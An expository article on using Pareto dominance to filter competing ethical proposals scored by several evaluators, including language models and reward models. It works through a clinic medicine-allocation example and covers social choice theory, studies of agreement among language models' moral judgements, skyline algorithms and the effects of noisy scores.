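# Pareto aggregation of competing ethical proposals from several evaluators: methods and pitfalls

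## Proposals, evaluators and the Pareto front

Pareto aggregation narrows a list of proposals when several evaluators judge them by conflicting standards. It discards a proposal whenever another scores at least as high with every evaluator and higher with at least one. The remaining proposals form the Pareto front, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Usually more than one remains, and the decision-maker then needs some other basis for choosing between them.

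A proposal can be a course of action, a policy, or an answer that an AI system might give. An evaluator can be a person, a moral theory turned into a scoring procedure, a language model prompted to judge from a particular standpoint, or a reward model (a model trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer). One evaluator may apply several criteria, such as welfare and fairness.

Pareto aggregation starts with a table of m rows, one for each proposal, and k columns, one for each evaluator. Each cell holds the score that one evaluator gives to one proposal, with higher scores being better. If a proposal has the top score in every column, it can be chosen without further analysis, but this rarely happens when the evaluators' standards conflict.

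### A clinic with too little medicine

Suppose a clinic has too few doses of a medicine for all the patients who need it, and has already promised the medicine to some of them. The staff have five proposals for allocating the doses. Three evaluators, each using one criterion, score every proposal from 0 to 10.

| Proposal | Welfare | Rights | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: greatest expected benefit | 9 | 2 | 5 |
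| B: half to patients already promised it, half by lottery | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C: keep every promise | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| D: first come, first served | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| E: greatest benefit, with a share reserved for under-served districts | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The welfare evaluator assesses how much health the doses are likely to produce. The rights evaluator assesses whether the clinic meets its obligations to particular patients, and the fairness evaluator assesses how evenly the chance of treatment is spread across the people the clinic serves. Proposal A does very well on welfare but badly on rights, because the patients with the most to gain are often not the ones to whom the clinic has made promises. Proposal C does very well on rights but badly on welfare.

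### Dominance and the front

One proposal dominates another if no evaluator scores it lower and at least one scores it higher. Write sᵢ(x) for the score that evaluator i gives to proposal x. Then x dominates y when

sᵢ(x) ≥ sᵢ(y) for every evaluator i, and sⱼ(x) > sⱼ(y) for at least one evaluator j.

The Pareto front of a set of proposals X is the set of those that no other available proposal dominates:

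F(X) = {x ∈ X : no y ∈ X dominates x}.

In the mathematical literature, the inequalities often point the other way. *Multi objective optimization* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics and *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization* (Ehrgott, 2012) both define the idea for quantities to be minimized, such as costs. Their definitions apply to scores, where higher is better, once the inequalities are reversed.

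In the clinic's table, B dominates D because it scores 6 to D's 5 on welfare, rights and fairness. Someone who cares about only one of these, whichever it is, prefers B to D.

No proposal dominates A, because doing so would take at least 9 on welfare and the next highest score is E's 8. C and E are also undominated, because C has the highest score on rights (9, followed by B's 6) and E has the highest on fairness (8, with no other proposal above 6). B has no top score, so it has to be compared with each of the others. A scores lower than B on rights (2 against 6), C on welfare (3 against 6) and E on rights (4 against 6), so none of them dominates B. D scores lower than B on everything, so B dominates D. The Pareto front therefore consists of A, B, C and E.

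Only B dominates D. A and E score below D on rights, and C scores below it on welfare and fairness. If the staff had not thought of B, the half-and-half scheme, then D, first come, first served, would also have been on the front, which is why the definition includes the word "available".

E does not dominate A, because it scores one point lower on welfare. It also scores two points higher on rights and three points higher on fairness, and many people would accept that trade, but the definition ignores the size of differences, so a single lower score is enough to rule out dominance. The advantage of comparing scores only within a column is that nobody has to say how many points of rights make up for a point of welfare.

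Two proposals with identical scores do not dominate each other, since neither scores higher anywhere, so both stay. Weak Pareto optimality is a looser standard, under which a proposal drops out only if another beats it on every score. If B's fairness score were 5 instead of 6, B would still dominate D, but D would be weakly Pareto optimal.

Dominance is a partial order. If B dominates D, and D dominates some sixth proposal, then B also dominates the sixth. Many pairs have no order, however, and dominance orders only one of the ten pairs in the clinic's table. On a finite list, the front is never empty. If we start from any proposal and keep moving to one that dominates it, no score ever falls and at least one rises at each step. We therefore never return to an earlier proposal, and because the list is finite, we must stop at one that nothing dominates. Every discarded proposal is thus dominated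 by at least one proposal on the front, so the staff lose nothing on these three evaluators' scores by discarding D.

### The Pareto condition

The Pareto front is easily confused with the Pareto condition, which is a requirement on aggregation rules. An aggregation rule turns the evaluators' scores or rankings into one choice, one ranking or a set of choices. Under the Pareto condition, if every evaluator prefers one proposal to another, the rule's result must also favor the first. The Pareto front is a set of proposals, and the staff can work it out before settling on a rule for choosing from it.

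This condition is easy to satisfy. All three evaluators prefer B to D, so a rule that ranks D above B violates it. The evaluators don't all agree on any other pair, so the condition doesn't directly limit how a rule orders the rest. A rule that copies the welfare evaluator ranks the proposals A, E, B, D, C, and a rule that copies the rights evaluator ranks them C, B, D, E, A. Both rules satisfy the condition, although their rankings disagree on every pair except B and D.

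The Pareto condition and dominance also treat ties differently. Dominance requires at least one higher score and no lower ones, whereas this form of the Pareto condition applies only when every evaluator prefers the same proposal. If B's fairness score were 5, the fairness evaluator would be indifferent between B and D. B would still dominate D, but a rule could rank the two as equal without violating the condition. A stronger version of the condition would require the rule to rank B above D.

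The condition belongs to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective one. The field's best-known result, Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, shows that no rule can meet all of a short list of reasonable-looking requirements. Modern statements of the theorem usually name one of these requirements after Pareto, though Ehrgott notes that the name does not appear in Arrow's original formulation.

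### Where the ideas came from

The idea is older than the name. Edgeworth (1881), in *Mathematical Psychics*, considered two people bargaining over two quantities that neither may change without the other's consent, for instance how much of one good the first hands over and how much of another the second gives in return. As long as some small change would leave both better off, they will agree to it. Edgeworth asked where they would stop, and found a whole curve of stopping points, which he named the contract-curve. From any point on it, a small step that benefits one party costs the other. With P and Π for the two parties' utilities, and x and y for the quantities, its equation is

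(dP/dx)(dΠ/dy) − (dP/dy)(dΠ/dx) = 0.

This is one equation with two unknowns, so it cannot determine a single outcome. Edgeworth concluded that a contract without competition is indeterminate, and that either competition or "ethical motives" must supply the missing condition. The clinic has much the same problem with its four surviving proposals, except that it has no market to supply that condition.

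Pareto was a free-trader who hoped to show that economics favours free competition. Mornati (2013), in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*, traces the successive versions of his argument. In his first proof, in 1894, Pareto added up the satisfactions of all the members of a society. The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that different people's satisfactions are not quantities of the same kind and so cannot be added. Pareto then reworked the proof by converting each person's gain or loss into an amount of a single good, because such amounts can be added. He first stated the final criterion formally in 1902, in a dispute with the mathematician Gaetano Scorza.

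Later writers mostly quote the definition in Pareto's *Manuale di Economia Politica* of 1906. Under that definition, the members of a community enjoy maximum "ophelimity" (Pareto's word for a thing's power to satisfy someone's wants) when every very small move away from their position would benefit some of them and harm others. Very small moves are possible with prices and quantities of goods, which vary continuously, but not with a list of five proposals, so the modern definition compares each proposal with every other one on the list.

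Pareto could not get the conclusion he wanted from his criterion. By 1906, as Mornati recounts, he had found that pure economics cannot establish whether private property and free competition or a collectivist economy is the better way to reach the maximum. In 1913 he introduced weights to address what a government should pursue for society as a whole. Each person puts a weight on everybody's gains and losses, and the government then decides how much each person's weighting counts. His example was a humanitarian who gives great weight to criminals and very little to their victims. A government that considers punishment necessary for prosperity will give the humanitarian's weighting a low value and the victims' a high one. Pareto got a definite answer this way, but it depended on a political judgement that is not part of the 1906 criterion.

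The name came decades later, and Ehrgott finds the phrase Pareto "optimum", still in quotation marks, in a 1950 book by the economist I. M. D. Little. In 1951 T. C. Koopmans, writing on production, called a combination of outputs efficient if no other possible combination contains more of some good without containing less of another. That year Kuhn and Tucker applied his idea to problems with several functions to maximise at once, which seems to be the beginning of multi-objective optimisation as a mathematical subject. None of the three used Pareto's name, and the earliest articles Ehrgott could find in optimisation journals that use it are from 1970. As a result, "efficient", "admissible", "noninferior", "nondominated" and "Pareto optimal" are all in use for one idea. Authors also differ on whether they apply these words to the options, which here are proposals, or to the rows of scores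 the options receive. The clinic's front is a set of proposals.

For Pareto, each column stood for a person, and each entry for how well that person's wants were satisfied. In the clinic's ethical evaluation, each column stands for a standard. Replacing D with B raises all three scores, so every evaluator approves of the change. But a patient at the head of the queue who has been promised nothing and loses the lottery gets the medicine under D and not under B. An economist would deny that the change is a Pareto improvement, since it leaves this patient worse off. When B dominates D, no evaluator objects to the change, but some patients may still have good reason to object.

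### The order of the work

Before the staff use the table, somebody has to choose the evaluators, since a different choice could change which proposals are on the Pareto front, and find out what their numbers mean. The staff can then find the front, which takes a minute for five proposals and three evaluators and considerably longer for large sets. They also need to ask what a place on the front proves about a proposal, and whether evaluators who agree do so for good reasons.

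The staff then have to choose between A, B, C and E. They might use the scores, the rankings alone, or their credences, meaning how strongly they believe each of the moral theories behind the evaluators. A developer who faces thousands of such choices may prefer to train a reward model that learns one score from many evaluators. Some of the surviving proposals may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good, and the staff will then need a defensible way to pick. Finally, they have to show the trade-offs to whoever answers for the decision and test whether slightly different scores would have changed the result.

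## Choosing the evaluators and reading their scores

Before the clinic's staff compare any proposals, someone has to pick the evaluators and collect their scores. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) splits the task of combining many people's ethical views into three decisions: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them).

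Baum argues that designers of AI systems that would act on society's combined views have to make all three decisions themselves, before the system starts learning. A group can vote on who gets a vote, but only once somebody has decided who takes part in that ballot. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote because men voted for it. Similarly, a system that learns its ethics from people can't work out which people to learn from, because it needs that answer before it has learned anything.

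The clinic's staff have given standing to three moral criteria but not to any particular patient. Suppose they add a fourth evaluator to represent the patient at the head of the queue, who is better off under D than under B. B then no longer dominates D, and D joins the Pareto front. Patients who will need the medicine next year also have a claim, but nobody can ask them. Baum discusses the same difficulty for future generations. Perhaps the only remedy is for somebody else to judge on their behalf, and the designers would then have to choose that person.

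How people's values are measured can change the result just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses. The estimated discount rates ran from −6%, which makes later gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes them worth nothing. Part of the spread came from asking about different things, such as money and health, but much of it seems to come from how the studies measured the rates. Baum also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that asks her how she ought to drive will save fuel.

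*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models' moral judgements shift with the language of the prompt, the persona it assigns and the framing of the question. Testing a model with one prompt is therefore not enough to trust it as a "rights evaluator". If rewording or translating the prompt changes how the model ranks the proposals, its scores depend on the wording as well as on rights.

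### Three kinds of aggregation

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of aggregation by what they combine. Value aggregation combines several moral considerations, such as privacy and public access, into a judgement of one option. Uncertainty aggregation combines judgements across possible facts or moral theories, weighting each by its probability. Social aggregation combines the views of different people.

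The clinic's table could be used for any of these kinds of aggregation. If one doctor cares about welfare, rights and fairness, she faces value aggregation. If she thinks that one of three moral theories is correct but doesn't know which, she faces uncertainty aggregation. If the columns come from three colleagues, the task is social aggregation. The scores are the same in each case, but the reasons for weighting them differ. A theory that is probably false should perhaps get little weight, whereas a colleague may have a right to be heard even if she is probably wrong.

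Baum and Slavkovik's main example is a moderation system that must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child. They mark each option as favourable, neutral or unfavourable on three considerations.

| | Naked child | Public domain | Historical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | favourable | neutral | unfavourable |
| Keep the post | unfavourable | favourable | favourable |

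Counting favourable marks favours keeping the post, by 2 to 1. Another rule uses only the most decisive consideration for each option. If that is the photograph's historical value for removal and the child's nakedness for keeping the post, both options are unfavourable, so they tie. Requiring two favourable marks permits only keeping the post, and treating any unfavourable mark as a veto permits neither option. Neither option dominates the other, because removal does better on the first consideration and worse on the other two. Both are therefore on the Pareto front, and the system's designers still have to choose among these rules.

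### Can people's votes settle it?

Baum and Slavkovik argue that asking the public and having the system follow the answer still requires someone to make moral choices. That person has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to represent stakeholders' views and which rule to use to combine them, and each decision can change the outcome. A developer may also bury these decisions inside a trained model, where nobody can easily inspect them.

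In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri try to let participants choose even the rule for combining their values. Participants state how far they favour a utilitarian principle, which aims at the greatest total, or an egalitarian one, which protects the worst off, and the method turns their answers into a single rule. But combining the answers also requires a rule, so Trevorrow and Ajmeri combine them under a range of rules and average the results. They stop adding rules when the next one changes the result by less than 0.005, a threshold they set arbitrarily.

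They tested the method on European survey data, treating each country as one participant, and scored five methods by how close each result came to the countries' own values. Their method came first with 76 points, against 70 for the runner-up, which ignores people's principles. When they used invented preferences about principles, the runner-up won in seven of eight cases. Letting people choose the principle therefore doesn't reliably produce a result closer to their values, though it may be fairer for other reasons.

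In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue for using social choice theory to combine people's feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system trains to score well with that model. When people disagree, the reward model already aggregates their preferences, but in a way that is hard to see and often flawed. Conitzer and colleagues would rather have developers choose the aggregation rule openly, which they expect to bring a fairer system, more accurate answers on factual questions (where varied contributors are less likely to miss something) and wider public acceptance. Social choice theory also covers how to select a representative group when it is impractical to ask everybody.

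The voters in their framework needn't be people. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that each person who ranks a set of answers could say how well each answer meets principles from a fixed list. The system would learn to rate answers on each principle and, separately, how to combine the ratings. The ratings would form a table much like the clinic's. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys the research since then, including proofs that particular alignment methods violate desirable properties of aggregation.

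The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject social aggregation, and Conitzer and colleagues accept that developers must think carefully about who the stakeholders are and how to weigh what they say. The clinic's staff can use social choice theory to prove that a rule ignores a unanimous preference, but not that a promise to a patient matters more than an extra year of somebody else's life. They will in effect take a position on that question by adopting any rule.

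### What the scores mean

B's score of 6 on rights ranks it below C, with 9, and above D, with 5. Dominance depends only on this order, so the staff could replace the rights scores with any other numbers in the same order and get the same Pareto front. Voting rules that work from rankings also need only the order.

Totals depend on the sizes of the scores, not only on the ranking in each column. If B's rights score rises from 6 to 8.5, the rights ranking doesn't change, but with equal weights B's total rises from 18 to 20.5 and passes E's 20. Anyone who adds the scores is therefore assuming that the sizes of the differences mean something and that a point is worth the same in every column.

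Another possible rule picks the proposal whose lowest score is highest. This rule makes sense only if a 4 on rights is as bad as a 4 on welfare. In the clinic example, it picks B, which scores 6 from every evaluator. Suppose the welfare evaluator marks more strictly and gives every proposal three points fewer. Every total falls by three, so E still has the highest total. But B's lowest score is now 3 while E's is still 4, so the lowest-score rule switches from B to E.

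Bargaining rules such as John Nash's rank proposals by multiplying the evaluators' gains over a disagreement point, the scores they would have without an agreement. If one evaluator switches to a unit half the size, her gains double, so every product doubles and the order stays the same. The evaluators therefore don't need a common unit, but the size of the differences within each evaluator's scores must be meaningful.

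| What the scores must tell us | Rules that need it |
|---|---|
| Only the order within each column | Dominance; voting rules based on rankings |
| Differences within each column | Nash's bargaining rule |
| Differences comparable across columns | Weighted sums; averages weighted by credence |
| Levels comparable across columns | Choosing the highest lowest score |

Normalisation is meant to give evaluators a common unit when they don't share one. But some people can't give meaningful score differences, because they hold what Baum calls protected values, which they refuse to trade. One member of staff may believe that the clinic must never break a promise, and another that it must never let a patient die to keep one. Measuring the strength of these views would produce two infinite values in opposite directions. Capping the strength of any view would make the calculation possible, but it would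 misdescribe what these people believe. Dominance avoids the problem because it needs only their rankings.

### Copies and near-copies

Suppose the staff enter the rights evaluator twice by mistake. With equal weights, the totals change as follows.

| Proposal | Three evaluators | Rights entered twice |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 18 |
| B | 18 | 24 |
| C | 16 | 25 |
| D | 15 | 20 |
| E | 20 | 24 |

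C now wins instead of E, although nobody has learned anything new about the promises. The front is still A, B, C and E, because the extra column repeats comparisons the staff have already made. A copied column distorts the result later, when the staff choose from the front with a rule that adds up scores or counts votes.

Baum worries that if AI systems had standing, somebody could copy one of them until the copies outvoted everyone else. Conitzer and colleagues call the relevant safeguard false-name-proofness, which means that nobody can gain by taking part under several names. The voting-theory term "independence of clones" concerns near-identical proposals, not evaluators.

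Exact copies are easy to spot, but it is harder to tell whether several language models are near-copies because they learned from similar text. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral cases to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, and had three human annotators judge each case. Pairs of models gave the same verdict 91.2% of the time, and pairs of humans 88.1%. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.815 among the models and 0.755 among the humans, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

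The models also gave more similar reasons than the humans did. In everyday cases, annotators and models picked from a list of ten principles to explain why an action was wrong. The average overlap between two models' selections was 0.687, compared with 0.420 between two humans and 0.350 between a human and a model. In cases about duties and excuses, humans cited promise-keeping more than any other principle (26.9% of their selections), while the models cited it much less. This difference would matter in the clinic, where the rights column is largely about promises. The study used only five annotators, all with a broadly Central European background, and one way of prompting the models.

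Other measurements suggest more variety. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies differ systematically in how much weight they give to moral concerns such as loyalty, though its sample of questions and answers was small. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) correlated models' moral scores across countries and topics, and found distinct patterns and some outliers. Models may agree about clear wrongdoing and disagree about contested topics, but these studies differ too much in their questions and models to establish that.

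None of them directly measures whether the models make the same mistakes, which is what the staff would need to know before averaging several models' scores. If n evaluators have errors of equal size, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. With three models and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to 3/2.6, or about 1.15. A second and third model would then add very little. High agreement alone doesn't imply such a correlation, since evaluators who are usually right will also usually agree.

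### Error or a conflict of values

Averaging makes sense when evaluators disagree because at least one of them is mistaken. If two doctors predict that a proposal will save different numbers of patients, pooling their estimates may give a more accurate one. But if one doctor cares more about saving lives and the other about keeping promises, a score halfway between theirs may represent neither doctor's view. To check which kind of disagreement they have, one can give both evaluators the same facts and the same definition of the criterion, and see whether they still disagree.

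In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat disagreement between language models mostly as error. They took 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model scored the narrator's conduct from 0 to 1 under five headings: justice, virtue, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), utilitarianism and common sense.

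The method assumes that under each heading the conduct has a hidden true label, acceptable or unacceptable. It starts with a guess about how each model tends to score acceptable and unacceptable conduct, and uses the guess to estimate the probability that each case is acceptable. It then uses those probabilities to revise the guess, and repeats the two steps until the numbers settle. Models that separate the two kinds of case clearly and consistently get more influence. The two labels start out equally likely, so the probability that a case is acceptable is

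γ = P₁ / (P₁ + P₀),

where P₁ is how likely the models' scores would be if the conduct were acceptable, and P₀ how likely they would be if it were not. Each is a product with one factor for every model.

This weighting works well even with a careless evaluator. Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. Under simple averaging, the fake model matched the group's verdicts better than any real model, because its extreme scores pulled the average toward them. Under their method, it matched poorly, and the real models' F1 agreement with the group changed by less than 0.1 points out of 100.

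Multiplying the models' likelihood ratios is valid only if the models err independently, so it overcounts copies of the same model. If one model's score is three times as likely when the conduct is acceptable as when it isn't, that score alone gives a probability of 3/4, starting from even odds. Including the same model twice, with the same settings, raises the ratio to nine to one and the probability to 9/10. Models that share a bias can also shift the consensus towards their own scores and then appear reliable because they agree with it.

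Yuan and colleagues then retrained Llama2-13B, the outlier in a group of four models, by adjusting its internal representations of the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism". Its agreement with the consensus rose from 37.68 to 58.96 on deontology and from 41.55 to 49.76 on utilitarianism. With a fifth model in the group, it gained about six points on each. When all four models were versions of Llama that agreed poorly with one another, retraining the weakest lowered its agreement.

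These figures show that a model can move towards a consensus, not that the consensus is right. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for "coherence over correctness", and they distinguish a plausible alternative view from a misunderstanding. But they identify misunderstandings by low agreement with the consensus, and a model with a plausible minority view would also score low. Every model was scoring the same named theory, so some of the disagreement probably was confusion about it. Still, on 400 cases with human ratings, the consensus matched the ratings only 56.25% of the time on deontology and 60.75% on utilitarianism, where chance would give 50%. It did better on the cases that people found clearest.

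Separate groups of ten Asian and ten European annotators also judged a few cases. In one, a man's fiancée had taken a job abroad and left him to date others, and he no longer wanted to keep her cat. The Asian group judged his conduct unacceptable under both theories, while the European group judged it acceptable. The models' consensus matched the Asian group's judgment. This disagreement doesn't show that the European group misunderstood deontology.

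In the clinic example, the rights evaluator is the outlier. The welfare and fairness evaluators both rank E above B, B above D, and C last, while the rights evaluator ranks C first. If the staff decided that the rights evaluator was therefore unreliable and dropped its scores, E would dominate B, C and D, leaving only A and E on the Pareto front. The staff would also lose the only scores that reflect the promises A breaks.

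### The order of aggregation

Even after the evaluators are chosen, the result can depend on what the staff combine first. Suppose three staff members must decide whether to break a promise to one patient in order to treat another. They agree that breaking the promise is justified only if it is necessary and proportionate.

| | Necessary? | Proportionate? | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
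| Evaluator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Evaluator 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

One majority finds the measure necessary and another finds it proportionate, so it passes if the evaluators vote on the reasons. If they vote on the verdict, it fails by two to one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and Conitzer and colleagues cite work by Christian List and Philip Pettit on such inconsistencies. If the clinic follows the vote on the reasons, it can publish a consistent explanation, but it commits itself to an action that most of the evaluators think unjustified. Following the vote on the verdict avoids this, but then no reason for rejecting the measure has majority support. The staff should choose between the two methods before they know which one gives the result they want.

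Numerical scores raise the same issue. Trevorrow and Ajmeri combine people's priorities among values separately from their judgements of how an action affects each value, then combine the results. Suppose Ann cares only about tradition and thinks a policy is good for tradition (+0.5) and bad for enjoyment (−1). Ben cares only about enjoyment and thinks the policy is good for enjoyment (+0.5) and bad for tradition (−1). Each gives the policy an overall score of +0.5. If we average their priorities and their judgements separately, both values get equal weight and the policy scores −0.25 on each, so the group opposes a policy that both members support, which violates the Pareto condition.

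Averaging can also create dominance where there was none. Suppose two evaluators each score proposals X and Y on welfare and fairness.

| | X, welfare | X, fairness | Y, welfare | Y, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluator 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

On the averages, X dominates Y by 6.5 to 3.5 on both criteria, so the staff would discard Y, even though evaluator 2 prefers Y on both. If each evaluator's score on each criterion has its own column, neither proposal dominates the other and both stay. Averaging treats the two evaluators' points as comparable, so evaluator 1's eight-point preference for X outweighs evaluator 2's two-point preference for Y. That may be right if both are estimating the same fact on the same scale. If they hold different values, the staff should find the Pareto front before averaging anything, and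 accept that fewer proposals will drop out with more columns.

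## Finding the front, and what being on it shows

With only five proposals, the clinic's staff can find the Pareto front by eye. For a longer list, they can use this procedure:

1. Sort the proposals by total score, highest first.
2. Put the first proposal on a list of survivors.
3. Compare the next proposal with each survivor, column by column. If a survivor dominates it, discard it. Otherwise, add it to the survivors.
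4. Repeat step 3 until every proposal has had its turn.

A proposal that dominates another has a higher total, so it comes earlier in the order. No proposal can therefore dominate one that came before it, and every survivor is certain to be on the front as soon as it joins the list. Sorting by totals doesn't commit the staff to treating a point of rights as equal to a point of welfare, because the totals only affect the order in which the staff check proposals. Any order that puts dominating proposals first leads to the same front.

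In the clinic, the order is E (20), B (18), A and C (16 each), then D (15). The staff put E on the list first. They add B because it scores higher than E on rights, A because it has the highest welfare score, and C because it has the highest rights score. E doesn't dominate D, because D scores higher on rights, but B does, so they discard D. They have compared eight of the ten pairs.

At worst, they would have to compare all m(m − 1)/2 pairs on all k columns. That is 30 comparisons of scores for the clinic and about 3.5 million for 1,000 proposals and seven evaluators, which is still little work for a computer. Scoring those 1,000 proposals takes 7,000 judgements, which will cost far more than the filtering if the evaluators are language models or people.

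Database researchers, who call the front a "skyline", have worked on much longer lists. Godfrey, Shipley and Gryz (2005), in *Maximal Vector Computation in Large Data Sets*, present a method that discards some items while sorting. Its average running time grows only in proportion to k × m if the scores are independent and evenly spread and there are few ties, but its worst-case running time grows with k × m². Older methods that split the list into halves have a better worst case, though Godfrey and colleagues prove that their average running time rises steeply with the number of columns. Chomicki, Ciaccia and Meneghetti, in *Skyline Queries, Front and Back*, point out that a method that relies only on pairwise dominance tests has to check every pair if no item dominates any other, so it takes longest when it removes nothing.

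The staff can also sort the whole list into successive fronts, which is called non-dominated sorting. They find the front, set it aside, find the front of the remaining proposals, and continue until none are left. In the clinic, the first front is A, B, C and E, and the second is D alone. Genetic algorithms such as NSGA-II use this sorting to decide which candidate solutions to keep and vary.

Treating the second front as a list of reserves can mislead, because a proposal there doesn't always move up when one on the first front is ruled out. Only B dominates D, so D moves up to the first front if the lottery in B turns out to be illegal, but stays where it is if C turns out to be impossible. D is also worse only than B, not than every proposal on the first front.

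### How long the front will be

A filter is only useful if it removes something. For scores that are independent across evaluators and have no ties, Godfrey and colleagues give a formula for the average size of the front. If E(m, k) is the expected number of proposals on the front with m proposals and k evaluators, then

E(m, 1) = 1 and E(m, k) = E(1, k − 1)/1 + E(2, k − 1)/2 + … + E(m, k − 1)/m.

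The formula follows from ranking the proposals by the last evaluator's scores, best first. Only the proposals above the i-th one can dominate it, and they already beat it in the last column, so it is on the front if none of them dominates it in the other k − 1 columns. Those columns are independent of the last one, so each of the first i proposals is equally likely to be undominated by the rest of the i in those columns. On average, E(i, k − 1) of them are, so the i-th proposal's chance of being on the front is E(i, k − 1)/i. Adding up these chances for all the proposals gives the formula.

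| Proposals | 2 evaluators | 3 evaluators | 4 evaluators | 5 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 11.0 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 14.3 | 27.9 | 43.9 |

The filter removes more than 16 of 20 proposals on average when there are two evaluators, but fewer than six when there are five. The clinic's front has four proposals, slightly more than the average of 3.3 that random scores would give.

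Many papers instead use the approximation (ln m)^(k−1)/(k − 1)!, given in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026). It is accurate when the number of evaluators is fixed and the list of proposals is extremely long. For 20 proposals and five evaluators, it gives 3.4 instead of 14.2, so the exact formula is better for short lists.

As evaluators are added, the filter eventually stops removing proposals. One random proposal beats another on all k columns with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the expected number of dominated pairs among m proposals is m(m − 1)/2ᵏ, as Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues note in *From Gaussian to stable and back* (2026). For 20 proposals, that is 47.5 pairs with three evaluators, about 12 with five and fewer than one with nine. Ilienko and Jin prove that for long lists the threshold is about 2.885 × ln m evaluators, or about 20 for 1,000 proposals. With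 many fewer evaluators, the number of dominated proposals grows without limit as the list gets longer, and with many more there are almost certainly none. Near the threshold, almost every dominated proposal is dominated by only one rival, as D is by B, so the staff discard it only if somebody thought of that rival.

Real evaluators are rarely independent, however. *Aggregate Skyline Join Queries* (2012) explains that a single item dominates all the rest if the columns are perfectly correlated, and that every item is on the front if they are perfectly opposed. In the clinic, welfare and fairness mostly agree, so only A and E would be on the front without the rights evaluator. Welfare and rights rank the proposals in nearly opposite orders, and these two columns alone would give a front of A, B, C and E, the same as all three columns. If two evaluators rank the proposals in exactly opposite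 orders without ties, one of them will rank any replacement lower, so every proposal stays on the front no matter how many other evaluators agree.

The length of the front is therefore a poor guide to how hard a moral question is. A short front may mean that one proposal is clearly good, or that the evaluators are several prompts to the same model. A long one may reflect deep disagreement or careless scoring. If the staff add a fourth evaluator that scores at random, it has an even chance of putting D above B, which would return D to the front. A random evaluator had very little influence in the method that Yuan and colleagues used to pool moral judgements, but under dominance it has as much power to block a comparison as any other evaluator.

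*A Survey of Skyline Query Processing* (2017) lists two techniques for shortening a long front. One, k-dominance, discards a proposal if another matches or beats it on a chosen number of columns and strictly beats it on at least one of them. In the clinic example, if two of the three columns are enough, E eliminates every other proposal, because it beats A on rights and fairness and beats B, C and D on welfare and fairness. The staff would have a single answer, but only because the welfare and fairness evaluators outvoted the rights evaluator in the comparisons with B, C and D.

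The other technique, skyline frequency, counts how many selections of columns put a proposal on the front. The clinic's three columns allow seven selections: each column alone, each pair, and all three together. E is on the front in five of them, A and C in four each, B in three and D in none. B has the lowest count of the four proposals that reach the front because it isn't any evaluator's top choice, although it is the only proposal that scores at least 6 with all of them. The count therefore favours proposals that one evaluator rates highest over compromises. Both techniques are rules for choosing, and the staff would have to defend them as such.

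Engineers have complained about long fronts for similar reasons. Wolfert (2026), in *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making*, argues that dominance soon stops separating the options as objectives are added, and that the front only narrows the options without choosing one. He proposes instead to combine the participants' preferences into a single score and pick the option with the highest score, which may lie outside the usual front. Picking an option outside the front can be reasonable when the columns are physical quantities, because more of a quantity isn't always better. A denser city, for example, is more efficient only until it becomes congested. In the clinic's table, though, the scores already express how good each evaluator thinks a proposal is, so choosing D would mean choosing a proposal that every evaluator considers worse than B. Wolfert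 is right that the front doesn't make the decision, but the hard part of his alternative is putting different people's preferences on a common scale.

### Noisy scores

Errors in the scores can hide dominance. If one proposal is better than another by every standard, and each evaluator independently has a 0.9 probability of ordering the two correctly, the staff see the dominance only when every evaluator is right. The probability of that is 0.9³, or 0.73, with three evaluators and 0.9⁷, or 0.48, with seven, so seven evaluators would miss the dominance more often than they found it. The probability is higher if the evaluators tend to err on the same comparisons, reaching 0.9 if they always err together.

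Errors can also create dominance that isn't there. Suppose two evaluators should prefer X and the third should prefer Y. With the same error rate, X appears to dominate Y if only the third evaluator errs (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081), and Y appears to dominate X if only the first two do (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009). The staff therefore have a 9% chance of wrongly discarding one of the two. This is less likely than missing a true dominance (27%), but it is probably worse than spending some time on a proposal kept by mistake, because nobody may look at the discarded one again.

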